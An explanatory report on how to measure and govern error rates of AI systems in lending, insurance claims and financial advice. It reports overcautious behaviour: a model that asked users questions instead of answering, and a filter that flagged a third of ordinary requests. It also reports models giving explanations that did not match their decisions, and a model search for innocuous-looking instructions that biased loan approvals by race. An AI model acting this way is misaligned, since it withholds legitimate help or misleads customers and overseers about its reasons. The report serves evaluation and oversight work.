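Gemma-3, like other language models, processes a file by passing long lists of numbers from one layer of its network to the next. Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference between these numbers for Black and white names. They then multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the middle layers while the model processed 32 applicants with white names whom it had previously approved. Nearly all the approvals became refusals. Adding differences between names associated with the same race had much less effect. The experiment shows that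 the model held racial information that could change a decision, even though its approval rates were equal. It does not show that the model discriminates in ordinary lending, where nobody would make this intervention.

In another of their experiments, a second model searched for underwriting instructions that would reduce approvals for Black applicants. One instruction it found was to favour people whose careers and home areas resembled those of the lender's most reliable past borrowers. The instruction did not mention race or names, but Gemma-3 then approved 15.6% of applicants with white names and 7.8% of those with Black names. A bank manager could write something similar in good faith, and the refusal letters might cite only an unconvincing professional background. A fairness test done before someone edited the instructions would not cover the edited system.

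The cause can also lie outside the applicant's file, because some systems retrieve similar past cases and give them to the model as a guide. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this by attaching three past cases to each new one and changing only their recorded outcomes. In one condition, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 5.6% of new cases when the three past cases were labeled "deny", and 44.1% when the same three were labeled "approve". The study covered approval decisions under nine public policies and a set of fictional ones, so the size of the effect may differ for loans. It also selected cases that the model approved between 25% and 75% of the time, and the effect would probably be smaller for clear-cut applications. Still, a lender that gave the model its past decisions could lead it to repeat past mistakes.

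Researchers can compare a model's explanations with those of a system that is easier to inspect. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) asked three open models how each item in a loan file affected the chance of repayment and used LightGBM, a conventional statistical model, as the benchmark. Agreement would show that the language model's reasons were sensible, but not that they determined a particular decision.

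A more direct test is to change the fact that the system gave as its reason. Suppose a system refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are 44% of income. The lender can lower the figure to 30%, change nothing else, and rerun the file several times. If the system still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The applicant may have had a poor payment history that was enough for a refusal by itself, so one unchanged answer doesn't prove that the explanation was false. But if this happens with hundreds of files, the lender should not send those explanations to customers.

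### What a bank's own figures show

Banks have much better access to repayment records than outside researchers, but the results they publish tend to be about speed. ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, ran a 12-week pilot with the software company Taktile in its lending to small and medium-sized businesses. The two companies turned 14 of the bank's credit policy standards into automated steps and used AI to look for rule changes that might help more businesses qualify. Changing a rule took 24 hours instead of six months, according to a joint press release carried by Business News This Week. They tested the possible changes on about 2,700 past applications and found that more customers could qualify with no increase in defaults.

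The time the bank needed to change a rule fell from six months to 24 hours, but that doesn't measure whether the change was right. The claim by Taktile's chief executive that lenders could approve small business loans in minutes is also only about speed.

The finding on defaults is more relevant, but it depends heavily on which applications were in the sample. The bank would have no repayment record for loans it refused under the old rules, and the businesses it refused are the ones a looser rule is supposed to help. The press release does not describe how the teams estimated whether those businesses would have repaid. The teams may have had a sound method, such as using records from other lenders, but outsiders can't judge it.

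The sample may also be too small to rule out a serious increase in risk. Suppose a new rule admits 100 more businesses and the bank's usual default rate is 3%. If the new borrowers are as safe as the old ones, about three should default. If they are twice as risky, about six should default, but there is still roughly a 14% chance of seeing three or fewer, which would look like no increase. Trying many rule changes on the same applications makes this worse, because the one that looks best may do so only by chance.

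The pilot is not an example of overreach, because the AI helped specialists find and test rules, and the bank would still put any change through its normal risk assessment and approval process. The result is a reason to investigate the new rules further, but it is not an error rate for AI lending decisions, and ABN AMRO did not present it as one.

### Denied claims and appeals

In insurance, much of the public evidence about automated denials comes from lawsuits over two older systems that don't use generative AI. The families of two deceased patients sued the US health insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, software that projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The patients had private plans under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the software to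 deny care that the plans should have covered, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

UnitedHealth's health services business, Optum, denies that the software makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson said that it is a guide to the help a patient may need and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's. The news outlet STAT had reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to each patient, staff would have had almost no freedom to depart from the projection, even though Optum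 calls the software a guide. They would have had more freedom if the goal applied to the average across many patients.

The court has not yet decided who is right. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's). These documents may eventually allow someone to estimate how often the denials were wrong. In August the two sides were still arguing about a late change to the company's defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

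Successful appeals can be a badly misleading measure of error rates. Suppose the invented insurer denies 1,000 of its 10,000 claims in a month. Fifty customers appeal and 40 win, a reversal rate of 80%. If the appeal decisions are correct, 40 of those 50 denials were wrong and 10 were right. Nobody has checked the other 950 denials, so the total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 40 to 990.

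The insurer could narrow this range by having experienced handlers review a random 200 of the 950 unappealed denials. If they find ten mistakes, about 5% of the unappealed denials were wrong, which makes roughly 88 wrong denials in all, or 9%. If they find 120 mistakes, the total is about 610, or 61%. Both results are compatible with the 80% reversal rate.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate on appeal higher than the error rate for all denials. However, some people with strong cases are too ill, busy or discouraged to appeal, so a low number of appeals doesn't mean that few denials were wrong. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the customer sent a document only afterward. In that case the insurer may have been right on the evidence it had, though perhaps it should have asked for the document.

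The litigation over Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software raises a different concern, that doctors may have provided hardly any check on the software. Hilton wrote in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the lawsuit accuses Cigna, another US health insurer, of using PxDx to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the plaintiffs say that Cigna's doctors used the software to deny thousands of claims at a time without meaningful medical review.

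Denying an insurance claim without proper review can be unlawful even if a careful doctor would also have denied it. In 2025, the court let legal claims of unfair competition and breach of duty against Cigna continue, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). It dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to the six named plaintiffs because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but let them amend their complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The number of insurance claims rejected in bulk may therefore indicate how widely Cigna used the process, but it doesn't measure how many patients should have been paid. The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

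### Tests of language models on claims

Few public tests have measured how well language models decide whole insurance claims. The most detailed recent one is *InsClaimBench* (2026), by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities. They worked with claims experts to break insurance policies and laws into small rules that are either true or false for a given claim. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol to write 3,780 car, property and health insurance claim files, and used the rules to calculate the right decision and payment for each.

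Six models decided whether to pay each claim, with accuracy ranging from 74% to 80%. Accuracy fell to between 48% and 73% when the amount also had to be right. Four human claims experts, who worked on about a tenth of the groups of related cases, made the right payment decision 96.8% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 95.5% of the individual rule questions correctly, but each claim involved about 23 rules on average, and it got all of them right in only 36.9% of claims. If errors were independent, the chance of getting 23 rules right would be about 35% (0.955^23), close to the observed rate.

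In 48% of all cases, GPT-5.6 Sol made the right final decision despite getting at least one rule wrong. An insurer that checked only the decisions would miss those errors, and a customer might receive the right answer with a false explanation. The researchers asked about the rules and the final decision in separate requests, so a wrong answer about a rule may not have affected the decision.

The test also changed facts, for example so that an exclusion no longer applied, to see whether the models would respond. When a change should have reversed an intermediate judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol had originally got right, the model gave the wrong answer about 30% of the time. Accuracy also varied by type of claim. Kimi K2.6, which had the best overall score for payment decisions, was right on 87% of car claims but only 70% of medical ones.

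The invented insurer's accuracy on its own claims could be much higher than on the benchmark, because many claims for cracked phones are routine, while most of the benchmark's files are variants in which the researchers deliberately changed an important fact. It could also be lower, because real customers leave out documents and contradict themselves, while the benchmark's invented files are complete and consistent. The overall accuracy figure also combines wrong denials with wrong payments. Two systems with the same score could harm customers to very different degrees if one's errors were mostly wrong payments and the other's were mostly wrong denials.

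GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the files and was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the results. To check, the researchers had a DeepSeek model write a second set. Accuracy on payment decisions changed by no more than about 1.1 percentage points for any combination of model and insurance type, so which model wrote the files probably made little difference.

Other research covers narrower parts of the process. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a system for reviewing appeals when an insurer has refused to authorise treatment in advance. It identifies three mistakes that simpler systems can make: approving by default, accepting a doctor's claim of urgency when the medical findings do not support it, and overlooking a faulty denial notice. These mistakes are worth testing for, but the study tested one of the system's main safeguards on only two cases, far too few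 to estimate an error rate.

*DRAssist* (2025) compares language models' answers on car-insurance disputes with judges' rulings. A ruling is a better standard than an answer calculated for an invented file, but it exists only for claims that someone took to court. Even if a model agreed with the judges every time, the insurer would not know its error rate for the far larger number of denials that nobody challenged.

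## What is known about error rates in financial advice

An adviser may never learn whether their advice was good, whereas a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. Bad advice, such as putting a house deposit into shares, can make money if the market rises, and sensible advice can lose it. Testers therefore have to judge the advice itself, which can be wrong in several ways.

### Four kinds of error

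Suppose a customer tells a bank's AI assistant that she has £20,000 saved and hopes to buy a flat in two years. She asks whether to put the money in a stocks and shares ISA, a UK account in which investments grow tax-free. The assistant recommends it, explaining that the whole sum fits within her £20,000 annual allowance and that growth of 5% a year would turn it into £22,050 by the time she buys.

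The allowance and the arithmetic are correct, so the answer contains no factual or calculation errors. It is still unsuitable for this customer, because shares can fall sharply within two years and she would have little time to wait for a recovery. The answer also has an omission, because the assistant never asked about debt. She owes £6,000 on a credit card at 24% interest, which costs her about £1,440 a year, more than the £1,000 her whole ISA would earn in its first year at 5%.

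A tester with only a list of tax rules and a calculator would pass this answer. The tester would have to compare the recommendation with what the customer said about the flat to see that it is unsuitable, and would have to know something the customer didn't mention to notice the omission.

### Tests on consumer questions

In September 2025 the UK consumer body Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools, covering money, consumer rights and two other subjects, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* Across all the subjects, Google's AI Overviews scored 70%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%, TechRound reported. One question contained a deliberate mistake, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed it. ChatGPT's answer could have led a customer to break the tax authority's rules, wrote Laughlin, in *Can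 you trust AI?*

A newer test by Which?, published in the second half of 2026, covered only personal finance. Researchers put 15 common questions to the free versions of five tools and scored each answer out of 20 on each of five qualities, including accuracy, usefulness and clarity.

| Tool | Accuracy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 68% |
| Copilot | 66% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 63% |
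| ChatGPT | 58% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 60% |

ChatGPT's 58% is a mark for quality, like an exam mark, so it doesn't mean that 42% of its answers were wrong. An answer with one serious mistake could still earn most of the points. A bank would need to know how many answers could lead a customer to do something harmful, which these marks don't measure.

Many of the mistakes were factual. ChatGPT described a product that did not exist when asked for the best savings rates. Copilot and Google AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had stopped applying in October 2024. ChatGPT directed a person with a lost pension to an advice service that had closed, and three of the tools answered a question about travel insurance with information that would not apply in the UK. The tools did better on questions whose answers were easy to find, such as how much the state pension is worth.

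A bank's own tool might do better than the free ones, because the bank could avoid some of these mistakes by giving it current rates and UK rules. Google objected, fairly, that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given different results when OpenAI tested it with web search switched on. One question can move a tool's average by almost seven points, so the test is weak evidence that Gemini is better than ChatGPT. It is stronger evidence that all five tools could make basic mistakes.

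*Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) used 504 questions from Reddit to test a small model trained for personal finance. Errors were most common in tax and insurance and least common in budgeting and debt management. However, a panel of language models scored the answers and may have missed errors that an expert would catch.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions from the three levels of the CFA exams, which investment professionals take. Missing or wrong knowledge accounted for 82% of the errors that o3-mini, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, made at the second level and 58% at the third. These percentages don't show how often the model was wrong. Exam questions supply the facts needed to answer them, so they can't test whether a model would have asked for those facts.

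### Whether the advice suits the customer

Competent advisers can disagree about the right portfolio for a client, so advice can't simply be marked right or wrong. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, instead estimated how much each fact about a client affected the advice. They gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products, then trained simpler statistical models to predict the recommended portfolios from the clients' details.

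In most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and the time until the client needed the money mattered much less, and income hardly mattered. The advice from GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, depended on a wider range of details. A model that relies mainly on risk tolerance might put the flat buyer's deposit into shares because she calls herself adventurous, despite her two-year deadline.

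Relying on a single answer about risk tolerance is especially risky because people often change their answer. A US survey asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take, and 41% chose a different answer the second time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave seven current models the financial details of 800 households from that survey. Each model advised every household twice, once with each answer, with all other details unchanged.

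For households whose answer had changed, the recommended allocation to stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating the same request moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. On the flat buyer's £20,000, a 30-point change would move £6,000 into or out of stocks.

Some of that movement may be justified, since the financial crisis fell between the two interviews and some people's attitudes really had changed. Bakshi and colleagues also do not claim that the models advise worse than people. They cite one study in which a language model responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers did. In another study they cite, human advisers often gave similar portfolios to very different clients, so their advice was consistent but would not have suited every client.

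Asking the client again seems to help. In a scripted test where the client corrected the answer when asked, one clarifying question cut the average change from 33.5 points to 1.9. Merely warning the models that the answer might be unreliable had a worse side effect. It led them to advise people who wanted no risk to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%.

A bank cannot count on customers to notice unsuitable advice. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study in which participants seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. They were more satisfied with assistants that had extroverted personalities, even though those assistants gave worse advice. High satisfaction ratings after a launch are therefore poor evidence of a low error rate.

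### Questions the assistant should have asked

An answer can omit relevant facts without stating anything false. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, studied this problem in Indian mutual funds. In one case, an investor asks how much she will receive if she sells her holding. The sale is worth 552,835 rupees, which would be the correct answer for a resident of India. But this investor lives abroad, so the fund must withhold tax and only about 536,350 rupees will reach her bank.

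When researchers removed an investor's residency from her records, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed in all 20 runs that she lived in India and never mentioned that her residency was missing. In a separate test with ambiguous data, only 1 of 162 answers from three older models included a question for the user. AI models graded those answers, and a person with financial training who rechecked 50 of them mostly agreed with the grades.

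Newer models did much better when the missing fact was in the customer's records. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked it up without prompting and gave the right answer in all 20 runs. Those runs covered only two cases, and the researchers had chosen the earlier models because they failed, so neither group's results give an error rate for ordinary questions. The flat buyer's credit card might be with another bank. Her own bank's records would then not include it, and the assistant would have to ask her about it.

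Chatbots do ask for more information when the need is obvious. In the newer Which? test, all five tools asked for the customer's salary before estimating how much she could borrow for a mortgage, and three also asked about her deposit. The need to ask about credit cards is less obvious when the customer's question is about an ISA.

Forcing a model to be more careful can make it less useful. Yadav and colleagues told a small open model to check that its data matched the question before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none, because the model asked the user a question in 33 cases. A bank that tracked only wrong answers would record a large improvement and miss that many customers had not yet received an answer.

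### Whether automated checks catch the errors

A bank can also have a second model check each answer before the customer sees it. Yadav and colleagues tried this with GPT-6.1 Sol. Given the question, the answer and the data behind it, the checker caught 23 of 44 answers that mislabeled a figure. With a plain description of what each figure measured, it caught 40. But it rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers, and it passed 42 of 52 that picked one meaning of a vague question without saying so.

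Ready-made safety filters are a cheaper option that screens requests and answers for forbidden content, usually violence, hate speech or crime. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four of these filters could recognise problems specific to finance, such as leaks of confidential information, market manipulation and improper investment recommendations.

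The test material came from four exercises in which participants deliberately tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. At least three trained reviewers labelled each item. The set contained 10,400 requests (5,898 unsafe) and 7,340 answers (772 unsafe). With their standard settings, the filters caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe requests and between 1% and 12% of the unsafe answers, so even the best filter missed roughly 680 of the 772 unsafe answers.

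Adding the financial categories to the filters' instructions improved one filter, ShieldGemma, which then caught 35% of unsafe requests and 25% of unsafe answers. But it also flagged 33% of 649 ordinary business questions. At that rate, a bank that received 10,000 such questions a month would needlessly block or review about 3,300 of them.

The study dates from April 2025, and newer filters may do better. It covers investment firms and capital markets, not advice to consumers, and its unsafe requests came from people trying to cause trouble. Still, a bank should not assume that a filter built for hate speech will recognise a breach of financial rules. Even a filter that detected every piece of investment advice would not solve the flat buyer's problem, because it would flag good and bad advice alike.

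### When imperfect advice is better than none

All these tests compare AI with a correct answer, but many customers have no good adviser to turn to. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI's future in retail finance that the FCA commissioned, reports that only 9% of people in the UK use traditional financial advice. About £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. An assistant that makes some mistakes could still leave many of these savers better off, and they go without that benefit each year that a bank spends perfecting it.

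*AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that advice from language models broadly agrees with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and invest as they age. However, the quality of the advice depends on what people ask, which may limit the benefit for people who don't know which questions matter.

In an April 2026 survey of 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review, 16% of those who managed any of their finances used AI to help. Only 40% of respondents knew they would have no formal recourse if they acted on a general-purpose tool's financial advice and it went wrong. Debt advisers told the review that they had to steer clients back to a safer course after those clients received incorrect information from such tools. The FCA will review the boundary of what it regulates within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

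A bank could reasonably argue that its own assistant would be safer than the tools customers already use, since the bank can supply current rates and handle complaints. The bank would also take on more responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for a wrong statement by its chatbot. That decision does not bind a British court, but a bank would be unwise to count on blaming the software.

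Comparing the assistant with no advice is fair only if the customer would otherwise have received none. A bank that closes its telephone advice line when it launches the assistant should compare the assistant with that line. For someone in debt, the alternative may be a trained debt adviser. The 9% figure also does not mean that all of the other 91% need advice, because some have simple finances or manage well on their own.

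How much a mistake costs matters as much as what customers would do without the assistant. Suppose 1,000 customers each keep £5,000 in an account paying 1%. An assistant points 950 of them to an account paying 4%, and they gain £150 each over a year, or £142,500 in total. The other 50 get bad advice and lose £200 each, or £10,000 in total. Even with this 5% error rate, the group is £132,500 better off than with no advice.

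Suppose the assistant advises 1,000 people on an irreversible pension decision and is again wrong for 50 of them, losing each of them £20,000. The total loss is £1 million. The other 950 would have to gain more than £1,050 each to offset it, and even then their gains would not restore the pensions of the 50 who lost money.

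## Setting authority, error limits and accountability before testing

An assistant that was wrong 5% of the time left the savers better off, while the same error rate cost 50 pension customers £20,000 each. No single error rate is acceptable for every system, so a firm has to work out what it can tolerate for each decision. It should do this before it tests anything, in this order:

1. Define the decision and what counts as getting it wrong.
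2. Choose the most authority the system may ever have over that decision.
3. Set the highest tolerable error rate at that level of authority.
4. Name the people who can approve or refuse each step.

The firm sets the system's authority before its error limit because that authority affects how much harm an error does. If a handler checks every draft, they will catch some mistakes before a customer sees them, so the firm can accept a system that makes more errors.

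Suppose the invented insurer withdraws its assistant and starts again. It still has 10,000 small claims a month, each for £1,500 or less. It defines the decision as whether the policy covers a claim and how much to pay. The assistant is wrong if it denies a covered claim, pays an excluded one, gets the amount wrong by more than £20 or gives the customer a false reason. The insurer includes false reasons because a model can reach the right decision despite misreading the policy, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in *InsClaimBench*.

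### Why limits written afterwards protect nobody

Suppose the insurer tests 500 claims and finds 15 errors, or 3%. If it had already set a written limit of 1%, the assistant would fail. Without a written limit, the head of claims could argue that handlers make errors at about the same rate, that four of the errors were debatable, or that five involved sublet flats, which are rare. Any of these arguments might be right. But everyone involved would know which limit allows the launch, and a limit adjusted to fit the result will almost never prevent one.

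If the original limit turns out to be a bad guess, the insurer can change it, as long as it keeps a record of the failed test, explains the change and applies the new limit to fresh claims. Someone also needs the power to enforce the limits, because a firm can ignore its own rules, as TSB did.

### How independently the system works

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way to describe an AI agent's authority. Hsu was once acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. He and two co-authors are affiliated with MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks and could have a role in the testing they propose. The paper is a working draft circulated for comment, so its categories are not an industry standard.

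Under one proposal, a firm would claim that an agent works reliably at a stated tier of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. A test can prove such a claim wrong, but it could hardly disprove a general claim that "our AI is safe". The idea of autonomy tiers comes partly from automated driving, and each tier is defined by what the agent does and what happens when it can't continue.

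| Tier | What the agent does | When it cannot continue | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, but cannot act | A person is already doing the task | Summarises a claim for a handler |
| T1 | Helps with one action each time a person asks | The person carries on | Drafts an email that the handler edits and sends |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, but a person approves each important one | The person takes over | Gathers documents and prepares a payment, then waits |
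| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | A person takes over on request | Settles routine claims and passes unclear ones to a handler |
| T4 | Acts without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system enters a tested safe state and a person hears afterwards | Pays small claims with a matching receipt and halts if the payment system fails |

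An agent is labeled U (unprofiled) if the firm has not specified its limits, actions or fallback. The assistant that the head of claims first launched looked like T4 because it sent denials without approval, but it was U because the insurer had set no limits in software and had not tested a safe state. Hsu and colleagues say that a firm with a U agent must fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept the high risk.

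An agent's tier depends on how staff review its proposals, not just on the software's settings. An agent is at T2 only if the approval logs show that staff take time over its proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If staff approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues class the agent as T3. They also point out that a well-designed T4 system can be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable. An insurer that cannot keep its handlers alert may therefore do better to fully automate a narrow set of payments than to rely on those handlers to step in when a broader system fails.

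Tier numbers can mislead when firms use different scales. The review by Mills has five levels, named after the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its fourth level, where a person signs off key steps, is close to T2, not T4. A board should see the level's description before it approves "level 4".

### What the system can do

Because the tier does not cover what the agent can do with its independence, Hsu and colleagues also sort actions into twelve classes, ordered broadly by how hard the actions are to undo and how much harm they can do.

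| Class | Action | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve records | Nothing to undo |
| A2 | Analyse or calculate | Nothing to undo |
| A3 | Draft text for a person | Fully |
| A4 | Recommend a decision or route a case | Fully |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Yes |
| A6 | Commit a change internally, such as closing a case | In part |
| A7 | Contact a customer or another outsider | With difficulty |
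| A8 | Make a limited transaction, such as blocking a card | In part |
| A9 | Move money | No |
| A10 | File a report with a regulator | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 | Change permissions or infrastructure | No, and it can add new risks |
| A12 | Create other agents or give them access | It can multiply the other risks |

Judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads records is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for an employee to approve with one click, because the employee can approve a wrong transfer in a second. Reading sensitive records can still be risky, so Hsu and colleagues add notes to the tier about the data an agent can see, its effect on customers and other factors.

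A loan-file assistant that reads payslips and drafts a summary for an underwriter uses A1 to A3 at T0. The lender needs to know how often the assistant's figures match the documents, because an underwriter might refuse a loan if it reads a monthly income of £3,200 as £2,300. The lender should also check what the assistant's login lets it do. Hsu and colleagues describe an agent whose policy allows it only to read but whose credentials also let it write. If the assistant also fills in the application, it needs A5, and Hsu and colleagues would place it at T2 if it pauses for approval before each entry.

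An advice tool that answers the flat buyer directly moves no money, but it is riskier than the loan-file assistant because no employee reads its recommendation before she does. It contacts a customer (A7) without approval, so it should meet the conditions for T4. Besides checking the tool's facts and arithmetic, the bank needs evidence that the advice suits each customer, that the tool asks about debts, and that software stops it from advising on subjects outside its limits, such as pension transfers.

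A claims agent that decides claims, writes to customers and pays them uses A1 to A7 and A9. The insurer needs the same evidence about reading and judgement, but it also has to show that the agent cannot exceed its payment limit, pay the same claim twice or send money to the wrong account. It should also find out what happens if the connection fails halfway through a payment. Even a 99.9% accuracy score on claim decisions would not establish any of this. The insurer still needs these checks if it splits the work among three agents, with one reading, one preparing the payment instruction and one submitting it. It has to test the three together because together they can move money.

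The classes are less useful for comparing payments with denials. They rank the denial letter (A7) as milder than a payment because an insurer can reverse a denial by paying later but may never recover a wrong payment. However, a denial is final for customers who never appeal, so the insurer should treat denials at least as strictly as payments.

The board therefore sets a ceiling on the assistant's authority. The assistant may eventually pay claims of up to £500 without approval, but a handler must approve every denial, and the assistant may never accuse a customer of fraud. Without a ceiling, the assistant's authority can grow through small changes that each look reasonable after a few good months. Permanent limits may be too strict when models improve this quickly, so the board can review the ceiling once a year. Good results between reviews are not a reason to exceed it.

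### What an error rate costs

The insurer can turn an error rate into a monthly loss with a short formula:

Monthly loss = N × p × (1 − c) × K

N is the number of claims a month, p is the error rate, c is the share of errors that someone catches before they reach a customer, and K is the average cost of an error that does reach one. The insurer estimates K at £600, which covers money the customer should have received, the customer's trouble and the work of correcting the error.

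| Error rate (p) | Share caught (c) | Escaped errors a month | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 200 | £120,000 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | £60,000 |
| 2% | 75% | 50 | £30,000 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 50 | £30,000 |

The last two rows show why the insurer has to decide the assistant's authority before testing it. A system that is wrong 2% of the time, with handlers who catch three-quarters of its errors, does as much harm as a system that is wrong 0.5% of the time with no check. If the insurer removes the check, the assistant's error rate has to fall to a quarter of its previous level to keep the loss the same.

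The formula also gives the highest tolerable error rate for a given loss. If the board will accept a loss of at most £60,000 a month, that rate is £60,000 ÷ (N × (1 − c) × K), which is 1% with no check and 4% with a check that catches 75% of errors. The insurer chooses 1% because it has not yet measured how many errors its handlers catch.

The £60,000 figure is a judgement, and the savings from automation are a poor guide to it because the insurer keeps them while customers bear much of the loss. Saving £70,000 a month in handlers' time would exceed a £60,000 loss, but would not compensate those customers. If K excluded their losses, the calculation would miss this harm. Suppose the assistant wrongly denies 200 claims and only one customer in 20 appeals. An insurer that counts only the appeals will record ten errors and a loss of £6,000, when the full loss is £120,000.

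K also depends on the mix of errors. At a 1% error rate, 50 wrong denials costing £1,000 each and 50 wrong payments costing £200 each add up to £60,000. If a model update changed the mix to 90 wrong denials and 10 wrong payments, the error rate would still be 1%, but the loss would rise to £92,000. The insurer should therefore set separate limits for wrong denials and wrong payments.

### Separate limits for severe errors

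The assistant can also have an acceptable average while making a few very bad mistakes. Suppose it makes 100 errors in a month. In 98 of them it gets the amount slightly wrong, at a cost of £100 each. In the other two it denies claims for leaks that the customers can't afford to repair. Their ceilings collapse, at a cost of £25,000 each, and both families lose the use of their homes. The total cost is £59,800, so the assistant has met the £60,000 limit as well as the 1% limit.

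The insurer needs to say in advance which errors it counts as severe and set a much lower limit for them. Hsu and colleagues do something similar with "floors", conditions that an agent must meet to be approved, whatever its average score.

A very low limit on severe errors is hard to verify, though, because the assistant could make several a year and still make none in a test of a few hundred claims. Taking the decision away from the assistant is often safer. The insurer could send every leak involving a ceiling or electrical wiring to a handler, and could block the assistant from marking anyone as a suspected fraudster. Some easy claims would then wait in the manual queue, but that is a minor drawback if it avoids errors that the insurer has no good way to count.

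### Whether human performance is the right benchmark

Handlers make mistakes too. The four claims experts in *InsClaimBench* made the wrong payment decision 3.2% of the time, on invented files that were harder than most phone claims. If the insurer's own handlers were wrong that often, they would make 320 errors a month, and an assistant with a 2% error rate would be an improvement. Requiring a 1% error rate would then leave customers with the worse process for longer. It therefore makes sense to measure the handlers' error rate, on the same claims and by the same standard, before setting the assistant's limit.

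Matching the average claims handler is not enough to justify giving an AI assistant the decision. Handlers tend to make different mistakes, so a customer who asks for a second opinion has a fair chance of getting the right answer. An assistant that misreads a clause about sublet flats may misread it for every customer with a sublet flat, and running the claim again may not help. Two processes with the same error rate can therefore cause very different amounts of harm. The handlers may also be a low standard if they are overworked or badly trained.

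The insurer could require the assistant to do at least as well overall as the insurer's claims handlers, and to meet the limits for severe errors and for each main type of claim. If the handlers don't meet those limits, the insurer has found a problem to fix whether or not it buys an assistant.

### Duties that restrict these choices

The law sets some limits that a firm cannot decide by weighing costs. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If a lender's language model produces convincing reasons that did not drive the decision, the lender has a legal problem even if the refusal was sound. A lender that can't show where the reasons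 come from should not let the model decide refusals.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when firms use it to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The rules for such systems cover risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, and the EU has deferred them to 2 December 2027. A lender choosing a system now will probably still be using it then, so it has reason to ask the supplier at the start for the records they require. The insurance category does not cover phone and luggage claims, however serious a wrong denial may be for the customer.

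US banking regulators have left generative AI out of their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

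The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. It therefore does not cover a language model that helps decide a loan, even though it covers a conventional scoring model doing the same job. The exclusion does not permit banks to skip testing, and the law on credit refusals applies whichever model they use.

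The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request would collect views without creating rules. In September, Hsu and colleagues still described the exclusion as a gap that made it harder for regulators to discuss agents' risks with banks.

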